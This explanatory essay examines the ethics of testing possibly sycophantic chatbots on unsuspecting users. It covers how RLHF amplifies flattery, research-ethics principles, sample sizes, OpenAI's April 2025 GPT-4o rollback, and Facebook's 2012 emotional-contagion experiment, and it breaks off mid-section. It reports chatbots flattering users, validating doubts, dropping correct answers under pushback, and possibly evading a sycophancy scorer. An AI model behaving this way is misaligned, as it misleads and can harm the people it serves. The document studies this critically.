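# The Ethics of Experimenting on Users to Detect Manipulative or Sycophantic AI Models

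## Approval-seeking models, user experiments and research ethics: the background

Companies that offer AI chatbots routinely try a new version on a random share of their users before giving it to everyone. Such a trial could show whether the new version wins people over by flattering them, if the company compares how much users like each version with how they fare after using it. But the company would have to give some people a chatbot it suspects is harmful, and those people have usually agreed to nothing beyond the terms of service. Whether a company may do this, and on what conditions, is a question that involves both machine learning and the much older ethics of research on human beings.

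### How ratings can reward flattery

Engineers turn a raw language model into an assistant partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes three steps. Raters first compare replies to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Engineers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by scoring each reply. Finally, they adjust the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies more often. Companies also use other signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, safety and whether users like a reply among the signals the company considers.

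This works as long as people prefer the replies that serve them. When they don't, a model can become approval-seeking, which means it tends to produce what earns good ratings from people, whether or not it serves them. The term describes behaviour and implies nothing about whether the model wants to please. The most common form is sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating the user against the evidence or the user's interest. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, GPT-4 correctly names China as the largest rice producer of 2020, but when the user doubts the answer, the model apologises and switches to India.

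Requests for personal advice rarely have an answer that can be looked up. For these requests, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the term social sycophancy, meaning affirmation of the user's actions, perspective or self-image. Suppose a user writes that she thinks she did something wrong, and the chatbot answers, "Your actions make sense. You did what is right for you." The reply both contradicts and flatters her, so counting how often a model disagrees with people will miss this kind of sycophancy. Counting agreement would also wrongly flag replies that agree with a user who is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines sycophancy as *inappropriate* agreement and grades each reply against the validity of the user's claim.

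Manipulation is influencing someone's beliefs or choices in ways that bypass or exploit their judgment. A compliment so gushing that the user discounts it is sycophantic but not manipulative, and a chatbot could manipulate people through guilt or false urgency without flattering them. Sycophancy and manipulation overlap when the user mistakes flattery for an impartial opinion. This seems to happen, since Cheng and colleagues found that people who had talked to a sycophantic model called it objective or fair about as often as people who had talked to a non-sycophantic one.

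Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and fitted a regression to see which features predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors, though truthfulness also helped and no single feature changed a reply's probability of winning by more than about six percentage points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta found a weaker and less consistent pattern in three datasets of human preferences. The preferred reply was more often the more validating of the two than the less validating, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but ties were the most common result in all three datasets. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, voters on the public comparison site Chatbot Arena favoured validation by 23.4 points, while annotators in a dataset built to capture diverse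 values leaned slightly against it. Raters therefore don't uniformly favour flattery, and much depends on who they are and what they think their job is.

A weak preference can still matter, because training amplifies it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how. A standard reward model assumes that the probability of raters preferring reply A to reply B is

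P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r is the score. In the idealised form of RLHF, training then multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(βr) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The number β stands for how hard the engineers optimise. Take a case in which raters choose the reply that agrees with a mistaken user over the one that corrects him 55 times in 100. The score gap is then the logarithm of 55/45, about 0.2. If the chatbot originally agreed with such users half the time, and all agreeing replies score alike, as do all correcting ones, training with β = 5 multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(5 × 0.2), or roughly 2.7. The chatbot now agrees about 73 percent of the time. A five-point tilt among raters has become a 23-point tilt in behaviour.

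Reward models' scores vary from reply to reply and can favor either agreeing with the user or correcting them. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a user's mistake or doubt, and had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring of several candidate replies, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the rest. This supports the idea that selecting replies by reward increases sycophancy when the reward model favors agreement. However, the prompts came from tests built to provoke sycophancy, so the 30 to 40 percent figure doesn't show how often reward models favor agreement in ordinary use.

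Sycophancy can come from information about the user as well as from ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points across 14 models. A chatbot that remembers its users may therefore flatter them more than it does in a laboratory test without that memory, which is one reason a company might want to test on real users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that it described in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* as "overly flattering or agreeable", and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

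### The A/B test

In an A/B test, a company randomly gives users of a live product one of two versions and compares the results. Each group and the version it receives form an arm of the experiment. Because users are assigned at random, a difference between the arms that is too large to be luck must come from the version they received. Randomized drug trials use the same statistics.

Software companies run these tests constantly because they are cheap and because people are bad at guessing what will work. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* (Kohavi, Tang and colleagues, 2020) reports that at Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft, about two-thirds of the promising ideas that engineers built failed to improve the metric they targeted. For search engines the failure rate was 80 to 90 percent. Yet a small change to ad titles on Microsoft's search engine Bing, which the company had given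 low priority, turned out to be worth over $100 million a year. The paper estimates that the three companies run more than 20,000 experiments a year, though each counts differently. Detecting tiny effects commonly takes over a million people per experiment, so the companies run many tests on the same users. Someone who opens Google or LinkedIn is in tens of experiments at once, too many to reasonably read a consent form for each.

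Chatbot companies have also adopted A/B testing. OpenAI was already a customer of Statsig, which sells A/B testing software, when it announced in September 2025 that it was buying the company. In *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025), OpenAI credits the platform with "a central role in how we ship and learn quickly".

A/B tests also have advantages for users. Engineers can start with one percent of users, watch the results almost in real time and stop an experiment that goes badly. But they judge how it is going by the metrics that the company computes. Kohavi and colleagues list page views, clicks, revenue, subscriptions, loading times and crashes, and treat more frequent visits as a strong sign that a change is useful. That is a reasonable guess for a search engine, but a much worse one for a product that people may return to because it tells them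 they were right.

### The Belmont principles and the review board

Discussions of research ethics in the United States usually start with the Belmont Report of 1979, written by a national commission that Congress created in 1974. The US Department of Health and Human Services publishes the full text on its page *Read the Belmont Report*. The report cites several abuses, including the Tuskegee study, in which researchers observed untreated syphilis in disadvantaged Black men and withheld effective treatment so as not to interrupt the project. It sets out three principles and ties each to a practical requirement.

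Respect for persons means treating people as capable of deciding for themselves, and protecting those who are less able to. In practice, it calls for informed consent. People give informed consent when they have been told about the procedure, its purpose and its risks, understand what they have been told, agree voluntarily to take part, and know they can withdraw at any time.

Beneficence means avoiding harm and doing as much good as possible, which in practice calls for weighing risks against benefits. Risk covers how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Research may benefit the subject, or it may benefit society by producing knowledge, but the subject's own risks and benefits normally carry special weight. The commissioners also wanted researchers to limit risks to those the study needs, and to ask whether it needs human subjects at all.

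Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it. Researchers should choose subjects fairly, and shouldn't pick people because they are easy to reach or manipulate. An A/B test that draws users at random can still be unfair, because users who are lonely, ill, or very young are more likely to be hurt by a flattering chatbot.

An institutional review board (IRB), which many countries call an ethics committee, applies these principles to particular studies. Researchers submit their plan before they begin. The board checks how they will obtain consent and judges whether the expected benefits justify the risks. It can approve the plan, ask for changes or refuse, and it can halt a study that breaks the conditions. The board is valuable mainly because it is independent, so the people who want the result do not decide alone how much risk others should run for it.

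It is less clear whether a product test belongs before such a board. The Belmont Report separates research, which tests a hypothesis in order to add to general knowledge, from practice, which aims solely at the well-being of a particular patient or client. An A/B test of a chatbot fits neither description well. It tests a hypothesis, but the company may want to know only which version to ship. The commissioners' general rule was that an activity with any element of research should be reviewed, which would cover a great deal of product testing. In a footnote, however, they declined to set policy for social experimentation because its problems might differ substantially from those of biomedical and behavioural research. Whether the Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with human subjects, binds a company is a separate legal question.

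### Telling users spoils the test

To get informed consent for a test of a suspect chatbot, a company would have to tell users that they might receive a version that flatters them. Users would then look out for praise and discount it, and the company would learn how people rate a chatbot they have been warned about. Cheng and colleagues suggest that preferences may shift once sycophancy becomes visible, much as people stop trusting a friend whose compliments turn out to be insincere. They didn't test this, but it is plausible enough to worry anyone designing such an experiment. If the company tells users nothing, they will react naturally, but the company will have used them without their knowledge.

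Psychologists have long faced this conflict, and the Belmont Report addresses it. Researchers may withhold some information if doing so is truly necessary to the study, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and there is an adequate plan, where appropriate, for debriefing, which means telling participants afterwards what the researchers did and why. Often it is enough to tell people that they are joining a study and will learn some features of it only at the end. Researchers may never hide a risk to get people to cooperate, and they must distinguish disclosure that would ruin the study from disclosure that would only be inconvenient. If a company's real concern is that users would opt out, disclosure is only inconvenient.

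The condition on risk is the hardest for a sycophancy test to meet. Minimal risk means that harm is no more likely or severe than what people encounter in daily life or routine examinations. The company can't easily show beforehand that a flattering chatbot meets this standard, because it is running the test to answer much the same question.

### Three tests that look alike

How serious the conflict is depends on what the company knows when it starts the test. A *routine candidate test* is an A/B test of a new model that the company believes is better and has no specific reason to think harmful. OpenAI describes this kind of test as a step in its release process. Once it has run safety checks on a model it believes may be an improvement, it gives the model to a small number of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage.

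In a *flagged candidate test*, someone has already raised a specific concern about the new model. The nearest public example is the update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Users in the A/B test seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The example is imperfect because the testers were concerned about tone and style and did not mention sycophancy, and because it is unclear from OpenAI's account whether they spoke up before or during the A/B test. Either way, once they had reported their concerns, OpenAI knew something about the model that the users trying it did not.

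A *deliberate exposure test* gives people a model known or built to be more sycophantic, in order to measure the effect. In one such test, by Cheng and colleagues, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. Participants who talked to the flattering version rated it more highly and were less willing to repair the relationship. This seems the most troubling of the three designs, since the researchers expected the flattery to do some harm, but they chose relatively low-stakes conflicts to limit distress. Their flattering model also endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial chatbots did, so it exposed participants to little that they couldn't have encountered outside the study. Stanford's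 IRB had approved the study, the participants had consented, and the researchers told them in a debriefing which kind of model they had talked to. OpenAI's description of its routine tests includes no such steps, although after the April episode the company said that it planned an opt-in testing phase for some updates.

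## What a randomized test of a more sycophantic model would measure

Suppose a company has two versions of its chatbot, S and N, which are as alike as engineers can make them except that S is more sycophantic. The company randomly assigns each of 100,000 users to S or N, with equal probability, for the whole test. While users chat, the company records an approval metric, a measure of how much they like the model, such as the share of ratings that are thumbs-up. Some weeks later it records a welfare outcome, a measure of how they are faring. It might ask whether a decision they made on the chatbot's advice worked out, or whether they have made up with a friend they had quarrelled with.

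Two subtractions then give the result:

approval difference = average approval with S − average approval with N

welfare difference = average welfare with S − average welfare with N

A positive approval difference is a sign of approval-seeking when the welfare difference is zero or negative, because people then like S better even though it has not helped them or has harmed them. If both differences are positive, S's extra agreeableness seems to have helped people on balance, and the company would have to reconsider whether S is sycophantic.

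"Zero" needs careful interpretation, because a survey that is too small will usually find no clear difference in welfare whether or not one exists. A company that ran such a survey could wrongly conclude that S was approval-seeking or that it was harmless. It should decide beforehand how large a loss of welfare would matter, and report the range of losses and gains consistent with the data.

The test has to randomly assign each user, rather than each conversation, to one version. If the same user got S on Monday and N on Tuesday, the company couldn't tell which version had affected her marriage. For the same reason, side-by-side comparisons, in which a user sees two replies and picks one, can measure approval but not effects on the user's welfare.

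The versions should also differ in little besides sycophancy. Researchers running a deliberate exposure test can arrange this by giving one model two sets of instructions, as Cheng and colleagues did. Ordinary product tests compare whole releases, which may also differ in knowledge, memory and tone. If the more sycophantic release also gives better medical answers, its good and bad effects on welfare may cancel out, and the company will learn only their combined effect.

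### Why users can't choose their own arm

A company could compare people who already choose a flattering model with people who don't, instead of assigning models at random. Some people kept choosing GPT-4o long after OpenAI had replaced it as the default. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI’s Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, which carries Wall Street Journal reporting, describes these users in early 2026. They had to pay at least $20 a month and pick the model from a submenu for every new chat. OpenAI said that 0.1 percent of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o each day. One of them, a marketer in Arizona, credited the model with talking him out of suicide. Another, quoted by Fortune (2026), wrote that other models could say "I love you" but only GPT-4o "made me feel it".

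People this attached to a chatbot probably differ from other users in many ways. If they were lonelier than average, the model might have isolated them, or they might have sought it out because they were already lonely. The comparison could also understate the harm, because people whom GPT-4o had hurt may have stopped using it.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that raises the same doubt. The research found that the people with the worst mental and social outcomes were, on average, those who used ChatGPT the most. Heavy use may have caused these outcomes, or people who were already struggling may have turned to ChatGPT more often.

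Statisticians can adjust for differences that the company has recorded, such as age or hours of use, but the company has no record of most of what matters in a person's life. Assigning users at random spreads lonely people, and every other kind of person, about evenly across both groups, whether or not anyone has measured the trait. Any remaining imbalance is due to chance and tends to shrink as the groups grow.

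### Why approval alone can't show the problem

Suppose 82 percent of ratings are thumbs-up with S and 80 percent with N. S would produce this result if it gave better answers, but also if it told more people they were right. Testing ten times as many users would make the company more certain of the two-point difference, but the company still wouldn't know which explanation is correct.

Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company also watches whether users return, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. But users can also return because ChatGPT flatters them.

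After the April 2025 episode, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This is an improvement if users tire of flattery after a few weeks, since they would then rate the model lower. But long-term satisfaction still measures only users' approval. A user who broke with her sister with a chatbot's encouragement may still be pleased with the chatbot a year later because it keeps telling her she was right.

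Some public evidence suggests that a model can win more approval from users without improving much in other ways. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, describes an OpenAI training method called "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day, and engineers trained GPT-4o on the users' choices. The Journal credits this training with much of the model's popularity, but prerelease versions that relied heavily on it hardly improved on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. The extra approval may have come from flattery, or from clearer or friendlier explanations, which can help people without raising a science score. To tell which, OpenAI would have needed to measure how users fared.

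A measure of user welfare is hard to choose because flattery can bias it. If the company asks users whether they made a good decision, those who spent a month hearing that they had will tend to say yes. The more sycophantic model would then appear to improve welfare for the same reason it raises approval. Better measures depend less on the user's opinion of the advice. An independent expert could grade a business plan, or a partner could report on the relationship, though asking partners would bring more people into the experiment.

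### How many users it takes

Statisticians use a rule of thumb for the number of people each arm needs:

n per arm = 16 × variance / (difference)²

The variance measures how much people differ on the outcome, and the difference is the smallest gap between the arms that the experimenter wants to detect. The rule assumes the conventional 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a real gap of that size, and the conventional 5% significance level, which is the chance of reporting a gap when there is none.

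The 16 comes from a calculation based on the standard error, which is the typical error in an estimate. For the gap between two averages, it is √(2 × variance / n), where n is the size of each group. The estimated gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as a finding at the 5% level. For the estimate to pass that threshold four times in five, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. Setting the gap equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives n = 2 × 2.8² × variance / gap². The multiplier, 2 × 2.8², is 15.7, which rounds to 16.

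Take the thumbs-up ratings first. For an outcome that is either yes or no, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of yeses. With p = 0.80 this is 0.16. To detect a rise from 80 to 82 percent, each arm needs

16 × 0.16 / 0.02² = 6,400 users,

each giving one rating. Many people never rate anything, so the company has to assign more users than this. If one user in 20 left a rating, it would need 128,000 per arm. That is still a tiny share of the 500 million people who, by OpenAI's count, were using ChatGPT each week in the spring of 2025, and the ratings come in while people chat.

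Now take the welfare survey. Researchers often express differences on such surveys in standard deviations, a unit in which the variance is 1. To detect a difference of 0.02 standard deviations, each arm needs

16 × 1 / 0.02² = 40,000 users

who complete the survey. If half of those invited do so, the company must assign 80,000 people to each arm. A test with only 6,400 completed surveys per arm could reliably detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations but nothing much smaller.

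An average difference of 0.02 standard deviations can hide serious harm to a small share of users. On a scale from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 20 points, that difference is less than half a point. It could mean that everyone is very slightly worse off, or that one person in a hundred has dropped by two full standard deviations while the other 99 are unaffected. The second possibility would be a disaster for a product with hundreds of millions of users. To tell the two apart, the company has to compare the worst-off users in each arm as well as the averages.

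Counting rare harms directly takes even more users. Suppose a particular crisis happens to one user in 10,000 with N and two in 10,000 with S. The average variance of the two arms is about 0.00015 and the difference in rates is 0.0001, so the rule gives 240,000 users per arm, even though the more sycophantic model has doubled the rate.

Welfare also takes longer to measure than ratings do. A user can rate a response in a second, but a friendship or a business venture may take months to go wrong. Everyone in the group given the more sycophantic model stays exposed to it while the company waits, and if the company stops early to protect them, it can't measure those later effects.

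Waiting also gives people time to drop out, and more may leave one model than the other. Suppose that S has no effect on welfare, but one in ten users of N finds it cold, leaves, and never answers the survey, while nobody leaves S. If those who leave were 0.2 standard deviations worse off than those who stay, the remaining users of N will look 0.02 standard deviations better off than the users of S. The company would find a harm that doesn't exist, of exactly the size it was looking for, and a larger sample would make it more confident in the error. The company can avoid this by surveying everyone assigned to either model, including people who have quit. That is expensive, and it may be difficult to do without revealing that there was an experiment.

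### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented A/B test of a sycophantic model is one OpenAI ran before it updated GPT-4o in April 2025, though OpenAI did not set out to study sycophancy. The two main accounts of the test come from OpenAI itself and from Hill and Valentino-DeVries, reporters for the New York Times, which interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some anonymously.

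OpenAI says the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One of them added a reward signal to the training, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment, so how much the ratings contributed remains uncertain.

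The candidate then went through the usual review. Offline evaluations, which score a model's replies to a prepared set of prompts, generally looked good. None of OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy, although the company had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while" and had researchers working on emotional reliance. Users in the A/B test liked the update, but some expert testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI chose to launch it rather than hold back an update with good test results because of a few people's impressions.

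The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI says it was clear by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday night, engineers changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since called the launch "the wrong call" and said that its A/B tests "didn't have the right signals" to show in enough detail how sycophantic the model was.

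Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers built many versions of the update and narrowed them to a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. The company then ran A/B tests on these, and the standout was a version known internally as HH. According to four employees, users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily. The return rate had by then become an important measure for the ChatGPT team. Picking the most popular of several candidates also optimises for approval, though much more weakly than training does.

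The two accounts differ most about the testers. OpenAI says they didn't flag sycophancy. The Times reports that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language, and that, according to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if colleagues discussed the worry but didn't raise it in the formal review. But the warning in the Times account is much more specific than a vague feeling that something was off.

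It seems fair to call this a flagged candidate test, although the Times account doesn't make clear when the testers spoke up either. If they did so only after the A/B test had ended, their warning applies to the launch and not to the test. But OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The Times also reports that in March, Altman and other company leaders received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and that Altman asked his lieutenants to look into it. Those emails concerned earlier versions, but HH was an update to the same model, trained with an added signal that rewarded pleasing people.

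The test exposed some users to HH and could not have detected what was wrong with it. A flattering model can raise every measure that OpenAI says it looks at in such tests. The company could therefore estimate the difference in users' approval but not in their welfare, however many users it enrolled. Worse, the result counted in HH's favour. OpenAI says that positive signals from users who had tried the model decided the matter. Without an A/B test, it would have had only its offline scores to weigh against the testers' doubts.

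OpenAI fell back to a late-March release called GG inside the company. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and the Times counted GG among them. OpenAI kept GG for its gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG was probably also the control in the A/B test. If so, the test compared two sycophantic models, and even a perfect welfare survey would have understated the harm, because it could only have shown how much worse HH was than a model that already flattered users.

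Outsiders can't check much of this. In Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), four former US government technologists ask which metrics OpenAI used, how the update scored on them and what score it needed to launch. They also ask how the company, once it knew, told users that they had been receiving sycophantic replies.

### What companies measure now

After the episode, OpenAI promised to improve its A/B tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good. Its later *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports scoring a random sample of replies from early A/B tests for sycophancy. GPT-5's replies were sycophantic 69 percent less often than the latest GPT-4o's among free users, and 75 percent less often among paying users. An offline evaluation showed a similar drop, from 0.145 to 0.052 on a scale where lower is better.

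This partly fixes the problem of April 2025, since the company can now see whether the arms differ in sycophancy as well as popularity. But OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5, and a model trained this way may learn to avoid the flattery the scoring system detects while still flattering people in ways it misses. The score also measures only what the model wrote, not how it affected the people who read it. The early GPT-5 tests were a good chance to measure that effect, because they randomly gave some users a far less sycophantic model while others kept the one they had. A survey of both groups some weeks later would have measured the difference in welfare without giving anyone a more sycophantic model than the existing one. It couldn't have isolated the effect of sycophancy, though, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways.

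Three months later, OpenAI extended the approach to conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes measuring how often the models responded badly in these conversations during A/B tests. The company warns that the results have "wide error bars" because bad replies are very rare and the tests are fairly small. The sample-size rule predicts this difficulty with rare events. GPT-5.1 Instant seemed to encourage emotional reliance somewhat more than the October version of GPT-5 Instant, but OpenAI had little statistical confidence in the difference, and it released the model while continuing to investigate.

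OpenAI's commercial reasons to track user approval had grown stronger. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Altman also called for "better use of user signals".

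In 2026 OpenAI added a test that it can run before any user sees a new model. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how engineers take recent conversations, delete the old model's reply, have the new model write another, and count the bad replies. The method examines one reply at a time and can't reliably measure behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000. No user sees the new replies, so the test can't measure their effect on user approval or welfare.

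Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also studies sycophancy in real conversations. It sampled a million of them from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. It then used a classifier, a program that categorizes text, to find those in which people sought personal guidance. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the company's finding that Claude was sycophantic in 25 percent of the conversations about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. Anthropic then added training data on such guidance, and says that its model Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when people asked about relationships. These figures, too, measure sycophancy in the replies and don't show how people fared afterwards.

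OpenAI's two most recent reports on A/B tests of its everyday ChatGPT models show how much such tests can influence a release decision. *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that a safety review during "online experimentation" found no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. In offline tests, the model had done slightly worse on emotional reliance, but the difference was not statistically significant. The online and offline results conflicted more in *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on an offline test of self-harm conversations, in which simulated users try to draw out bad replies over a long exchange. The online experiment again showed no increase in undesirable replies, and OpenAI released the model.

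This looks a little like April 2025, again with a worrying result from inside the company and a reassuring one from users. The user result is better evidence this time because OpenAI counted harmful replies rather than thumbs-up ratings. The two results may both be correct, since the simulated users are deliberately extreme and most real ones are not. But OpenAI reports the online result without a sample size or a margin of error, and by its own earlier account, measurements of this kind are imprecise. A small test can show no increase even when a rare problem has become more common. The company says it will keep monitoring and will investigate why the online and offline results disagree, but it will have no control group unless it keeps some randomly chosen users on the old model.

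## The 2014 Facebook emotional contagion experiment

The best-known precedent for testing something potentially harmful on unsuspecting users is a Facebook experiment. For one week in January 2012, the company altered what 689,003 people saw on its site to find out whether their friends' emotions would spread to them. This was a covert field experiment, meaning one run on people in their ordinary setting without their knowledge. The public learned of it in June 2014, when *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Adam Kramer was a data scientist at Facebook, Jeffrey Hancock was a professor at Cornell University, and Jamie Guillory had been Hancock's graduate student when the experiment ran.

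### What Facebook did

A Facebook user's friends usually post more than she can read, so an algorithm chooses which posts appear in her News Feed. Kramer and colleagues altered this selection in two parallel experiments, one omitting some posts that contained a positive word and the other omitting some that contained a negative word. Each time a user loaded her feed, each such post had a 10 to 90 percent chance of being omitted, depending on her user ID. An omitted post could appear the next time she loaded the feed, and she could always find it on her friend's own page. The experiments did not affect private messages.

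Software sorted the posts by looking for words on a standard list, so the researchers never read them. A post counted as positive if it contained at least one positive word.

Removing posts from people's feeds could change how they behave regardless of what the posts contain, so each experiment had a control group that lost a similar share of posts at random. The two control groups had to differ because 46.8 percent of posts contained a positive word and only 22.4 percent contained a negative one. A person who lost a tenth of the positive posts had to be compared with someone who lost 4.68 percent of all posts, and a person who lost a tenth of the negative posts with someone who lost 2.24 percent.

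About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted at least one update during the week. The software calculated the percentage of words in their updates that were emotional. The last column gives each change in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

| Posts left out | Words counted | Change from control (percentage points) | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | −0.1 | 0.02 |
| Positive | Negative | +0.04 | 0.001 |
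| Negative | Negative | −0.07 | 0.02 |
| Negative | Positive | +0.06 | 0.008 |

The reported effect size of d = 0.001 looks like a misprint. For two groups of equal size, d is roughly 2t/√N, where t is the test statistic and N is the total number of people. Kramer and colleagues report t = 2.71 for that result, and N was about 310,000, which makes d about 0.01. The same formula reproduces the other three reported values. Critics nevertheless focused on the smaller number.

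People also wrote less when their feeds contained less emotion. Those who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3 percent fewer words than their controls, and those who saw fewer negative posts wrote 0.3 percent fewer.

### What such a small effect can mean

The psychologist John Grohol, quoted in Language Log's *Emotional contagion*, dismissed the result as a statistical blip with no real-world meaning. He was wrong to call it a blip, because the two main effects were more than five standard errors from zero, which makes luck a very unlikely explanation. Kramer also understated the result in a public statement defending the study, reprinted in FutureFive's *Facebook fights back with official response to 'emotional' study* (2014), when he said that the impact had been the smallest that statistics could detect. By the rule of thumb for sample sizes, a study with 155,000 people per arm can reliably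 detect a difference of 0.01 standard deviations, half of what he found.

The effect on the average person was small. Kramer put it at one fewer emotional word per thousand. The psychologist Tal Yarkoni, in *In defense of Facebook*, compared it to raising the average height of American men by a twentieth of an inch. The paper argued that small effects add up, and that at Facebook's size in early 2013, even the smallest would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

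Both points are fair, but neither shows whether the experiment hurt anyone. An average shift this small can hide serious harm to a few people, and Kramer and colleagues published only averages, so readers can't tell whether it did. "We don't know if anybody in the study group killed themselves," the law professor James Grimmelmann told the Los Angeles Times (*Facebook experiment becomes a debate over power and consent*). Nothing in the results suggests that anyone did, but the researchers measured no welfare outcome that could have shown it.

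The experiment also measured words, which are only a rough guide to feelings. Yarkoni imagines a user who is about to post about a wonderful day at the beach, but decides not to after seeing that an acquaintance's father has died. She is being tactful and isn't necessarily sadder. The measure could also miss real sadness. Someone who felt too low to post all week would have been left out, because the analysis covered only people who had posted.

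### How the experiment escaped outside review

No IRB reviewed the experiment before it ran. Facebook wasn't required to seek a review, and Cornell's IRB decided that the academics' part fell outside its programme. According to a university statement quoted in The Cornell Daily Sun's *Facebook Offers Apology Following News Feed Study Involving Cornell Professor* (2014), the board concluded that Hancock was "not directly engaged in human research" because Facebook had conducted the research independently and he had seen results but no individual, identifiable data.

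The published paper makes the academics' role sound larger. A note in it credits all three authors with designing the research, but only Kramer with carrying it out and analysing the data. Kramer then wrote in his public statement that he had designed the experiment himself. Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist, told VentureBeat (*Cornell University*, 2014) that joining the initial discussions and helping with the design was part of the research, and that Cornell shouldn't describe it as analysis of something Facebook had already done. Yet she agreed that Cornell didn't have to review the study. Under non-binding federal guidance, which the university had adopted as its own policy, contributions like these did not count as engaging Cornell in research.

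This is an odd place to draw the line, because the risk to users came from the design, and the academics could help with that without board review so long as Facebook ran the experiment and kept the personal data. Yarkoni thought the ethics of the academics' conduct depended on whose idea the experiment was. He saw nothing wrong with what they did if Facebook had conceived it for its own purposes and only later decided to publish, but thought they had acted unethically if they had conceived it themselves and deliberately arranged to avoid review. The public record doesn't show which happened.

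The journal didn't catch the problem either. According to Retraction Watch, Susan Fiske, the psychologist who edited the paper, told The Atlantic that the authors' letter claimed Cornell had approved their work on a "pre-existing dataset". The authors wrote in the paper that the work was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy, which every user accepts before opening an account, "constituting informed consent for this research".

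After the outcry, the journal published an editorial expression of concern, a formal warning to readers that does not retract the paper. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, editor-in-chief Verma (2014) acknowledged questions about informed consent and the chance to opt out. He repeated the authors' claim about the Data Use Policy and their explanation that Cornell's IRB had put the project outside its programme because Facebook had conducted it "for internal purposes". He said that Cornell had since confirmed this explanation.

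Verma wrote that obtaining consent and allowing people to opt out are "best practices in most instances" under the Common Rule, which PNAS follows as a matter of policy. But Facebook, as a private company, "was under no obligation to conform" to the rule when it gathered the data, and the rule did not bar the authors from using them. The editors had thought it appropriate to publish based on the information they had received. Verma was still concerned that Facebook might have gathered the data in ways "not fully consistent with the principles" of informed consent and a chance to opt out.

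Verma's notice describes how Facebook, Cornell and PNAS each had a reason not to examine the risk, so no independent party examined it. He did not accuse anyone of breaking a rule.

### The objections and the replies

Some critics called the experiment illegal, which is a separate question from whether it was unethical. Critics raised several kinds of ethical objections, and defenders answered some better than others.

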